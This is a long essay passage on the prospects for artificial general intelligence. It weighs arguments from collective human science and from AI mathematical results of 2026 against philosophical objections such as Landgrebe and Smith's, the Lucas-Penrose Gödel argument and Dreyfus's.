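### Larger teams and longer training

Lone discovery has become rarer. In a 2007 paper, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. By the end of the period, a team-written paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

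*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that new scientists have to learn more and more before they reach the edge of a field. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower subject and work with people who know the rest. American patent records show both responses. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, while teams grew by about 17% a decade and inventors became less likely to switch fields. The Wright brothers designed, built and flew the first aeroplane themselves, but Jones notes that the jet engines of a modern airliner alone require about 30 engineering specialities.

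Advances also take more work than they used to. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also estimated that growth per researcher across the American economy had halved about every 13 years. Chip designers in 2014 were presumably no less intelligent than their predecessors, so a scientist's achievements are a poor measure of their intelligence.

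Jones's figures show how little of science one person can learn in a lifetime, but not that each brain suits only one part of it. A child starting school today could enter any of those 30 specialities, though not all of them. This limit doesn't necessarily apply to machines, since a developer can train one model on most of the published literature.

### Navigation by a ship's crew

Tools and colleagues can also change the kind of thinking that a task requires. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins observed navigators on a US Navy helicopter carrier and described their work in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, the crew had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic device and reported each bearing by telephone to a recorder. Another crew member then drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship was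 where three lines met. The chart and protractor let the crew find the position by drawing lines instead of doing trigonometry. Hutchins called this distributed cognition and treated the crew and its instruments together as the system that found the position.

On one voyage the ship lost power as it entered a harbour, and the gyrocompass failed. The sailors then had to add four numbers to get each bearing, and at first they made many mistakes. They passed parts of the sum back and forth, and about halfway through the next 66 bearings they settled into an efficient routine that nobody had designed. Hutchins argued that the group had found the solution before any member understood it.

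Hutchins's account of ship navigation is good evidence that a group can have an ability that none of its members has. But Hutchins also describes how sailors start by sighting landmarks and move up to recording and then plotting, so the senior ones know the junior jobs and can catch mistakes. Unlike a telescope, which has only one use, a sailor can learn all of these jobs. An institution of this kind, such as a ship or a laboratory, depends on members who can learn its different jobs, which chimpanzees could not do.

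### Why a community should split its bets

A community can also divide its efforts among rival approaches, which is part of what philosophers mean by the division of cognitive labour. Philip Kitcher modelled this mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

A small example in the same spirit has ten chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, and only one can work. The evidence gives method A a 70% chance of being the right one and method B a 30% chance. Each chemist who uses the right method has an even chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If a chemists use A and b use B, the chance that somebody succeeds is

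0.7 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^b)

| Chemists using A | Chemists using B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 92.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

A chemist who only wants to use the right method will choose A. If all ten reason this way, the group does much worse than it could. They behave differently if they compete for a prize that goes at random to one of those who succeed. When everyone uses A, each has about a 7% chance of the prize, while the first to switch to B would have a 15% chance. Chemists keep switching until three use B, after which nobody gains by moving. Kitcher concluded that ambition, which looks like a bad motive for a scientist, can bring a community closer to the best division of labour than a pure love of truth.

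The example shows that good individual reasoning can produce bad collective research, and that rules about credit can partly correct this. Here the community provides speed and a reason to diversify, but the example doesn't show that it has a kind of intelligence its members lack. One chemist with ten times as long could make six attempts with A and four with B and have the same 97% chance.

### Recent versions of the argument

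Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues complained in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as "autonomous rather than social and relational". One of them, the sociologist James Evans, developed the idea with other co-authors in a 2026 essay in *Science* on collective machine intelligence. People working together solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and Evans and his co-authors expect AI agents working together to do the same.

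The network scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, criticised this in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also make their members stupider, and cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale. He suggests that the two tendencies might now be in balance, in which case adding AI agents would bring little further progress. Holme admits that nobody knows whether they are, and thinks people should stop relying on analogies between AI and human society, including his own. His warning about the analogy is sound, but his evidence from science is weaker, because total output can rise even as output per researcher falls. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also make a general standstill look unlikely.

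A different version is mainly about how AI will affect the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They attribute people's power over nature to knowledge and tools, and new tools take time to have an effect. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

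Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials unless trials also become faster. In *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that some knowledge is not written down. Foreign delegations travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his methods from a blueprint. Frey adds that one weak part can make a whole innovation fail, as when a faulty rubber seal led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger.

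These are good reasons to expect delays, but artificial general intelligence could exist despite them. A hospital could take ten years to adopt a machine already as capable as its best doctor. The institutional argument weakens the case from human cognition only if it shows that individuals contribute little to the intelligence of their institutions.

### What one scientist can add

Srinivasa Ramanujan's career is hard to explain by institutions, tools and division of labour. He learned much of his mathematics in southern India from a borrowed book that listed about 5,000 results with few proofs. In 1913 he sent about 120 theorems to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. Some were already known and a few were wrong, but others were so strange that Hardy thought they must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan depended on earlier mathematicians, and without their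 journals he wasted years rediscovering known results. But plenty of other people had access to the same book and far better libraries.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tracked the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, which suggests that the scientists who died were hard to replace. But a later study of 452 such deaths found that scientists who had never worked with the deceased scientist then published about 8% more in that scientist's field, and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. An eminent scientist can apparently hold others back as well as help them.

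### Copies of one machine

If institutions supply much of human intelligence, engineers can try to build those too, and OpenAI has already done something like this. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), reported that a swarm of 10,000 agents produced the company's Navier–Stokes result in September, at a cost of millions of dollars. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI proved its result for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, a case expected to be much easier than the unforced problem that carries the prize.

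The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and argues that people divide their labour to work around individual limits. No one can fit all knowledge into one head, live long enough to master everything or pass a trained brain to a colleague. A machine that learned contract law, the essay argues, could share the relevant weights with other machines, so it would not need markets or committees. Commenters objected that copies that keep learning in different jobs may change so much that they can no longer exchange what they have learned, and that a copy working for one company will know things it must not tell a copy at another.

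In the example of the ten chemists, a developer could assign six copies of a model to method A and four to method B, the best division, which competing chemists do not reach. But identical copies share their mistakes, so if the model's estimate wrongly gave B no chance of working, none of them would try it.

### A proof from one prompt

The AI discoveries of 2026 allow a direct comparison of the two views, but only if each result is separated into what the model added, what it took from human writing, and what checking tools and organisation contributed.

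On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game has variables and rules about pairs of them, and under each rule the value of one variable fixes the value of the other. If every rule can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by guessing one value and following the consequences. The conjecture concerns games in which a few rules must fail. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. Nearly all experts take NP-hard to mean intractable.

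In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two that researchers had mostly used. A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition to expose errors. So the model seems to have supplied the central construction, while the question, the idea of using codes and much of the surrounding theory came from the human literature. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that companion papers, which prove some of the conjecture's best-known consequences directly, build on established results.

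There was little organisation on the machine's side. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took its ChatGPT Pro service about three hours of thinking on average. However, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours for each problem solved. OpenAI also needed a large list of questions, which mathematicians had spent decades writing.

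Checking tools mattered much more. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, but the proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Among the rest, OpenAI withdrew three papers or claims within days and repaired 14. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI system that found substantial mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints without a formal proof checker, so AI can also do some of the checking.

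People were also working on the Unique Games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) says that three days later, he and two doctoral students posted 95 pages proving a weaker relative of the conjecture, after Minzer had spent seven years researching related questions.

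AI systems also appear to have made a multiple discovery in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, on the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar. Ogburn and Thomas would presumably have said that existing mathematics had made the discovery possible. The shared date is weak evidence for this, since one company may have held its proof back until the other published, but the shared technique is better evidence. Each system would still have had to work out the proof, as Newton and Leibniz each had to work out calculus.

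### Three experts and a model

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one in time proportional to the network's size without making random choices, and the best known method was only slightly slower. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that reaches that speed without random choices. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the argument carefully, then made it simpler and clearer.

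This case is hard to reconcile with the view that scientific ability belongs to institutions. The model had earlier research on spanning trees to build on, as any specialist would, and three people chose the problem and verified the answer. But if the reported account is right, one commercially available system found the step that researchers in the field had been unable to find, without a laboratory or a large team. A doctoral student who did the same would be credited with an individual discovery.

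Other projects divided the work in the opposite way. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a mathematical physics paper, states that its authors reached the main ideas without AI by February. They later used two OpenAI models to prove seven technical lemmas and propositions, and reviewed each proof before including it.

### The Yang–Mills committee

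In another physics result, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical theory of forces between elementary particles, exists as a well-defined object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* how a committee of five physicists and mathematicians assessed the proof. A computer had already verified the formal proof, so the committee had to decide whether the theorem in Lean was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

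Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction, which makes it hard to tell how much the model added. This doesn't by itself make the achievement less than a human one, because every physicist builds on earlier work and some fail to credit it. But anyone who thinks a machine produced the proof alone will overestimate the machine, just as anyone who takes Hassabis's example of the 747 as the work of a single engineer will overestimate the engineer.

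A human institution played an essential part in this case. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from definitions, but it can't check whether those definitions capture what physicists mean by a theory. In 2026 five experts took several weeks to make that judgement, though another AI system might learn to make it.

### The disputed enzyme

The evidence is weakest in biology. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took roughly 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time employment. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen,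 considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times, for its September article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If Anthropic is right, this may be an ordinary multiple discovery. The people who directed the search deserve much of the credit if Mestre is right about their guidance. The agents relied on sequences that biologists had collected over decades, and the number of agents mattered because there was so much to search. No equivalent of Lean could confirm what the enzyme does, and its function was still unknown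 as of early October.

The difference between mathematics and biology fits what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Most human scientists would also struggle to write a good paper without a supervisor, colleagues and referees. The agents' failure therefore suggests that current models need some of the same support, or better judgement of their own, but it does not show which.

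## Whether a computer can do what a brain does

According to the argument from the human example, a computer could have general intelligence because the brain does. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the premises for this inference in *The Singularity* and called it the emulation argument. The argument from the human example predates the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026, which are not copies of brains.

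1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.

Emulating a brain, in this sense, means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers concludes that such an AI will exist within centuries unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it.

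### Support for the premises

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws, both individually and in how they affect one another. Other organs seem to fit this description, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. The main alternative is that something nonphysical helps control the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little reason to think that it affects behaviour in a way nobody could emulate. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

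To support the second premise, he argues that a computer can simulate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of a machine's smallest parts reproduces the machine. This argument is about what is possible in principle and ignores how much computing power the simulation would need. Practical proposals start from neurons instead of particles. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of a fruit fly's brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and their connections. Each model neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. When the researchers activated the cells that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other cells a fly needs to start feeding. So a very simple description of neurons can capture some behaviour, although the model did not learn and a human brain has nearly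 700,000 times as many neurons.

The third premise is true almost by definition if intelligence means intelligent behaviour. John Searle argued in 1980 that such behaviour is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, and argued that the man understands none of the questions. Chalmers thinks this objection fails, but he avoids it here by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. Even if Searle is right and an emulated doctor might understand nothing and feel nothing, its diagnoses would be as good as the original doctor's.

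### Copying a brain and matching it

Emulation is only one way to build a machine with human abilities. Chalmers also lists artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, though he doubts direct programming will succeed. He notes that emulation has a limit the others may not have, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, draws a related distinction between simulation and emulation. One program simulates another if it gives the same results, and emulates it if it also gets them in the same way. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by different steps, so each simulates the other without emulating it. Most AI researchers want only the results. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers,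 but we can fly." The results don't have to match those of any particular brain, because people differ and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

Showing that nobody can copy a brain would not rule out artificial general intelligence, because a machine could use a different design. But a different design isn't guaranteed to work as well as a brain, so giving up on copying removes the simplest reason to think a machine can match people.

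### The double pendulum

The most direct objection is that a thing's existence does not show that software can reproduce it. Critics point out that software cannot perfectly simulate even a double pendulum (one rod hanging from the end of another), which is far simpler than a brain.

A double pendulum with enough energy is chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. *Using Machine Learning and Neural Networks to Analyze and Predict Chaos* (2025) describes two simulated pendulums that start with one angle a tenth of a degree apart. The gap grows by about 0.83% at each time step, with 500 steps per second. At that rate it would reach 100 degrees in under two seconds. If the pendulums started a thousand times closer together, reaching 100 degrees would take less than two seconds longer. Predicting the motion a minute ahead would require knowing the starting angle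 to more than a hundred decimal places.

Fixed equations determine the motion of a double pendulum, but *Computational Physics* (2015) explains that even two identical pendulums will diverge if they start slightly differently. If software fails to reproduce a double pendulum because it cannot follow the same path, then a second double pendulum also fails to reproduce the first.

Producing behaviour of the same kind is much easier. The lower arm of a double pendulum sometimes flips over the top, at moments that look unpredictable. Haham and Kol (2026), in *Flip rate prediction in the double pendulum*, worked out how often this should happen on average. For a given energy, they calculated the total volume of possible states, where a state is a combination of positions and momenta, and how much of that volume crosses the top per unit of time. Dividing the second by the first gives the expected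 flip rate, which was within 1% of the average over many simulated pendulums. For individual chaotic runs, the typical error was about 1% in the middle of the energy range and 2.6% over the whole range.

A machine that replaces a translator has to produce good translations, but not the exact sentence that one translator would have written on a given day. Turing relied on the same distinction when he replied that a digital computer could imitate a differential analyser without predicting its exact output. Many human abilities also withstand small disturbances. A person asked for seven times eight says 56 before and after a cup of coffee, although the coffee changes the state of a vast number of molecules in the brain.

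The comparison is limited because a nurse's competence, unlike a flip rate, is not a single average. Haham and Kol's result shows that chaos need not prevent a good model, but it doesn't show that anyone can make a good model of a brain. The critics are also right that existence alone proves little about software, since a simulated pendulum cannot knock over a real glass. The emulation argument avoids this problem only for abilities that produce information, because a simulated calculation still gives a real answer. Physical work such as surgery would also require a robot.

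### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued for years that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) based the case on conversation. They argued that three obstacles are insurmountable: no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, dialogue varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and much of what speakers mean never appears in their words. They then developed the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

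*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the book against newer objections. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. In their view, a person living among other people is a complex system, whose parts depend on one another and on context, and whose range of possible states keeps changing. They hold that mathematics can model such systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes, and conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent.

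Landgrebe and Smith's main technical claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9. After 20 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $265 on average, while the median player has about $35.

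Machine learning has trouble with processes that keep changing, because its usual guarantees assume that future cases will resemble the training data. A model that did well in training may therefore do badly later.

This is a real difficulty, but it is a weak argument for impossibility. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is regular in a way that real complex systems are not, so if those systems are impossible to model, there must be some reason beyond non-ergodicity. The lack of a guarantee that the future will resemble the past also doesn't mean that learning will fail. People have no such guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains still cope with non-ergodic processes. They are strict materialists, so they must accept that a physical system can do this.

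### Their answer to computability

The obvious reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that physics is computable. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that this requires a quantum computer, which uses quantum states to calculate. An ordinary computer can do the same calculations, but as far as anyone knows, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the system. If Deutsch is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate it.

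Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- A simulation needs the right equations and starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing roughly 10^26 interacting particles and everything around them that exchanges energy or information with them.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events, so it would not predict an open environment.

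The first answer is correct, but the emulation argument requires only an approximate simulation of brains, not a perfect simulation of everything. The second answer would be decisive if a simulation had to include every particle. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary, but the fly model produced useful results without describing any particles. The third answer sets a standard that people don't meet. An experienced nurse cannot predict what will happen on a ward next week, so a perfect simulation of that nurse could not predict it either.

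In their second answer, Landgrebe and Smith also concede a great deal. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state needed to simulate a brain, but they do not claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had them, and they describe simulation in principle as compatible with their view. They make a similar concession about neural networks. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks therefore have enough representational power, but doubt that training can find the right settings. This dispute is about what engineers can discover, and it includes a separate argument that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

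### Whether a model has to be perfect

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, had already criticised the book for confusing two meanings of "cannot". Saying that people cannot model a complex system may mean that they do not currently know how, or that it is logically impossible. Turing proved an impossibility of the second kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith support their claim that the necessary mathematics will never exist by citing the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

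Rapaport also questions whether an AI needs a perfect model. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't meet. Every model leaves things out, and a mind that tried to take everything into account could never act. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because the only way is by ladder and no ladder is long enough. Rockets reached the Moon, and AI may also succeed by another method.

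Rapaport's reply is persuasive, and he made it despite his doubts about current AI. He thought that systems like ChatGPT did not really understand language and that statistical learning would probably need help from symbolic methods. But he shows only that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved their conclusion. Even if we can build a good enough model for driving, we might not be able to build one for other work, and we can only find out by trying.

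### Gödel's theorem

Another objection comes from logic. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic is incomplete. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any such system S, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in S". If S is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true.

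Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so it cannot prove that system's Gödel sentence, but a person can see that the sentence is true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Lucas needed only this one difference for his conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that he did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

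The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F plus the assumption that I am F. So I know the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But the larger system cannot prove it, so F did not capture all my reasoning. Penrose concluded that human understanding depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

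The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and Raatikainen explains in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* how much that would require.

Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Adding this conjecture to basic arithmetic as an axiom produces a system that is consistent if and only if the conjecture is true. If it is false, a finite calculation can show that some even number is not the sum of two primes, which contradicts the axiom. Anyone who could always see whether a system was consistent could therefore have settled the conjecture at once, which generations of mathematicians could not do.

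People can't reliably judge their own consistency either. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he thought were laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied to this kind of objection that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But engineers can also build a machine that checks its own assertions for contradictions and revises them.

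Raatikainen concludes that Gödel's theorem refutes only the view that people know with mathematical certainty both which formal system matches their minds and that this system is consistent. A person's mathematical ability could still match a system too complicated for anyone to recognise. C. H. Whiteley made a simpler reply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas could not say so without contradicting himself. Nobody concludes from this that Lucas was less intelligent than they are.

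Even if Lucas were right, the consequences for general intelligence would be small, since a machine that could not recognise certain Gödel sentences could still practise law or medicine. Penrose's view would matter more if the quantum process he thinks computers lack were necessary for ordinary understanding. Chalmers points out that engineers might then build a device that used this process. Such a machine could do what a brain does, but it would not be an ordinary computer.

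### Dreyfus and embodied skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption, then common in AI, that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to facts. Rules need interpreting, and any further rules for interpreting them need interpreting too. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a practical familiarity with their surroundings. He and his brother Stuart later described how skill develops. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver goes by the feel and sound of the car and often cannot state a rule.

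Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, which did not acquire common sense from hand-written rules. But as Chalmers notes, this is an objection to rule-following symbolic systems, and Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work mechanically in some other way. Neural networks are an obvious candidate, since nobody writes down the rules by which a network recognises a face. This reply is stronger than the corresponding one to Penrose, because neural networks run on ordinary computers.

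In the late 1980s, the Dreyfus brothers accepted that neural networks avoided some of their criticism, but they still thought a network would need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to generalise as people do. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat pointed to a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, a blind woman who could not use her hands but had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Hubert Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that moved around in the world. This is true, but it makes the claim much weaker, because it leaves open which bodily experience a learner needs and how much.

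Landgrebe and Smith make a similar claim about practical intelligence, which they say works unconsciously. They argue that a machine could never acquire it because no suitable training data could exist. Driving is a partial counterexample. Waymo's cars learned much of it from simulation and data from their own sensors, without anyone first putting a driver's feel for the road into words. But driving uses only a few controls, so it is weak evidence that a machine could learn nursing or carpentry.

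### What present systems can test

The objections based on the double pendulum and Gödel's theorem would be compatible with almost any machine, including a fluent chatbot or an AI that proves new theorems. Landgrebe and Smith's arguments do lead to predictions about such systems.

In 2019, they accepted that machines might manage dialogue in very restricted settings, but not in general. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested several systems over 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

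The conversations lasted only five minutes, most interrogators made small talk, and the effect of the instruction shows that style mattered a great deal. Landgrebe and Smith had also said that Turing's own version of the test was not a useful criterion. But small talk with a stranger can turn to any subject, and their 2019 argument about training data gave no reason to expect that a machine could manage even five minutes of it. People, who are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, wrote the text that trained GPT-4.5, and the model still learned to produce similar text.

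Landgrebe and Smith now predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this was false long before they wrote it, since language models already coped with users' paragraphs, nearly all of which are new to them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, and Qwen3's training text contains at most 36 trillion of them. Landgrebe and Smith may mean that machines cannot cope with new kinds of problem, but Astra had already finished nearly all the private ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules nobody had published.

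Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores are unreliable because the answers leak into the training data. OpenAI found in February 2026 that 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited from a popular programming benchmark had serious flaws, and that several companies' models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. This is good evidence against that benchmark, but leaked answers cannot explain a correct proof of an open problem, because there was no solution to leak. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture three days before the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper.

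Landgrebe and Smith's best defence is that mathematics has explicit rules, so success there is weak evidence of what machines can do in open environments. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a better test, and the best AI agent now succeeds on about two in five of them. Landgrebe and Smith can say that no machine will ever do the rest, but no one could have predicted from their argument that machines would get this far.

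The proofs also count against Penrose's explanation of mathematical understanding, though they do not refute his logic. Ordinary computers found constructions that had escaped specialists for years, so at least that much mathematical creativity does not require a process that no algorithm can reproduce. But none of these systems emulates a brain, so their success is not evidence for Chalmers's second premise, that people will be able to emulate one.

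## Whether engineers can find what evolution found

Even if a computer could in principle do what a brain does, engineers might never find the right program, or might need more computation than anyone could pay for. The usual reply is that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding or planning, so people who can plan should manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that this should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aircraft. Chalmers, who proposed the emulation argument, has also defended a version of this argument from evolution.

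In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that if a blind process found a design for human-level intelligence, such designs can't be extremely rare among possible programs, so engineers should find one too. The second is that if computers become fast enough, engineers can use brute force, simulating evolution until intelligence appears.

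The argument from difficulty assumes that engineers are good at the kind of search evolution carried out. Turing expected an experimenter to search faster than evolution did. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence about engineers has to come from outside evolutionary history. They add that anyone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because such engineers could also solve problems that evolution could not.

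### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computation the brute-force argument requires, since testing whether a simulated animal is intelligent means simulating its brain. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, the total would be 10^24, and they multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Human brains hardly affect the total, because before farming they contained fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

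The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. For each simulated second, a very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per neuron, a highly detailed one takes up to about 10^10, and one that lumps many neurons together may need only one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, though multiplying their own figures gives a low end of 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would have reached only about 10^31.

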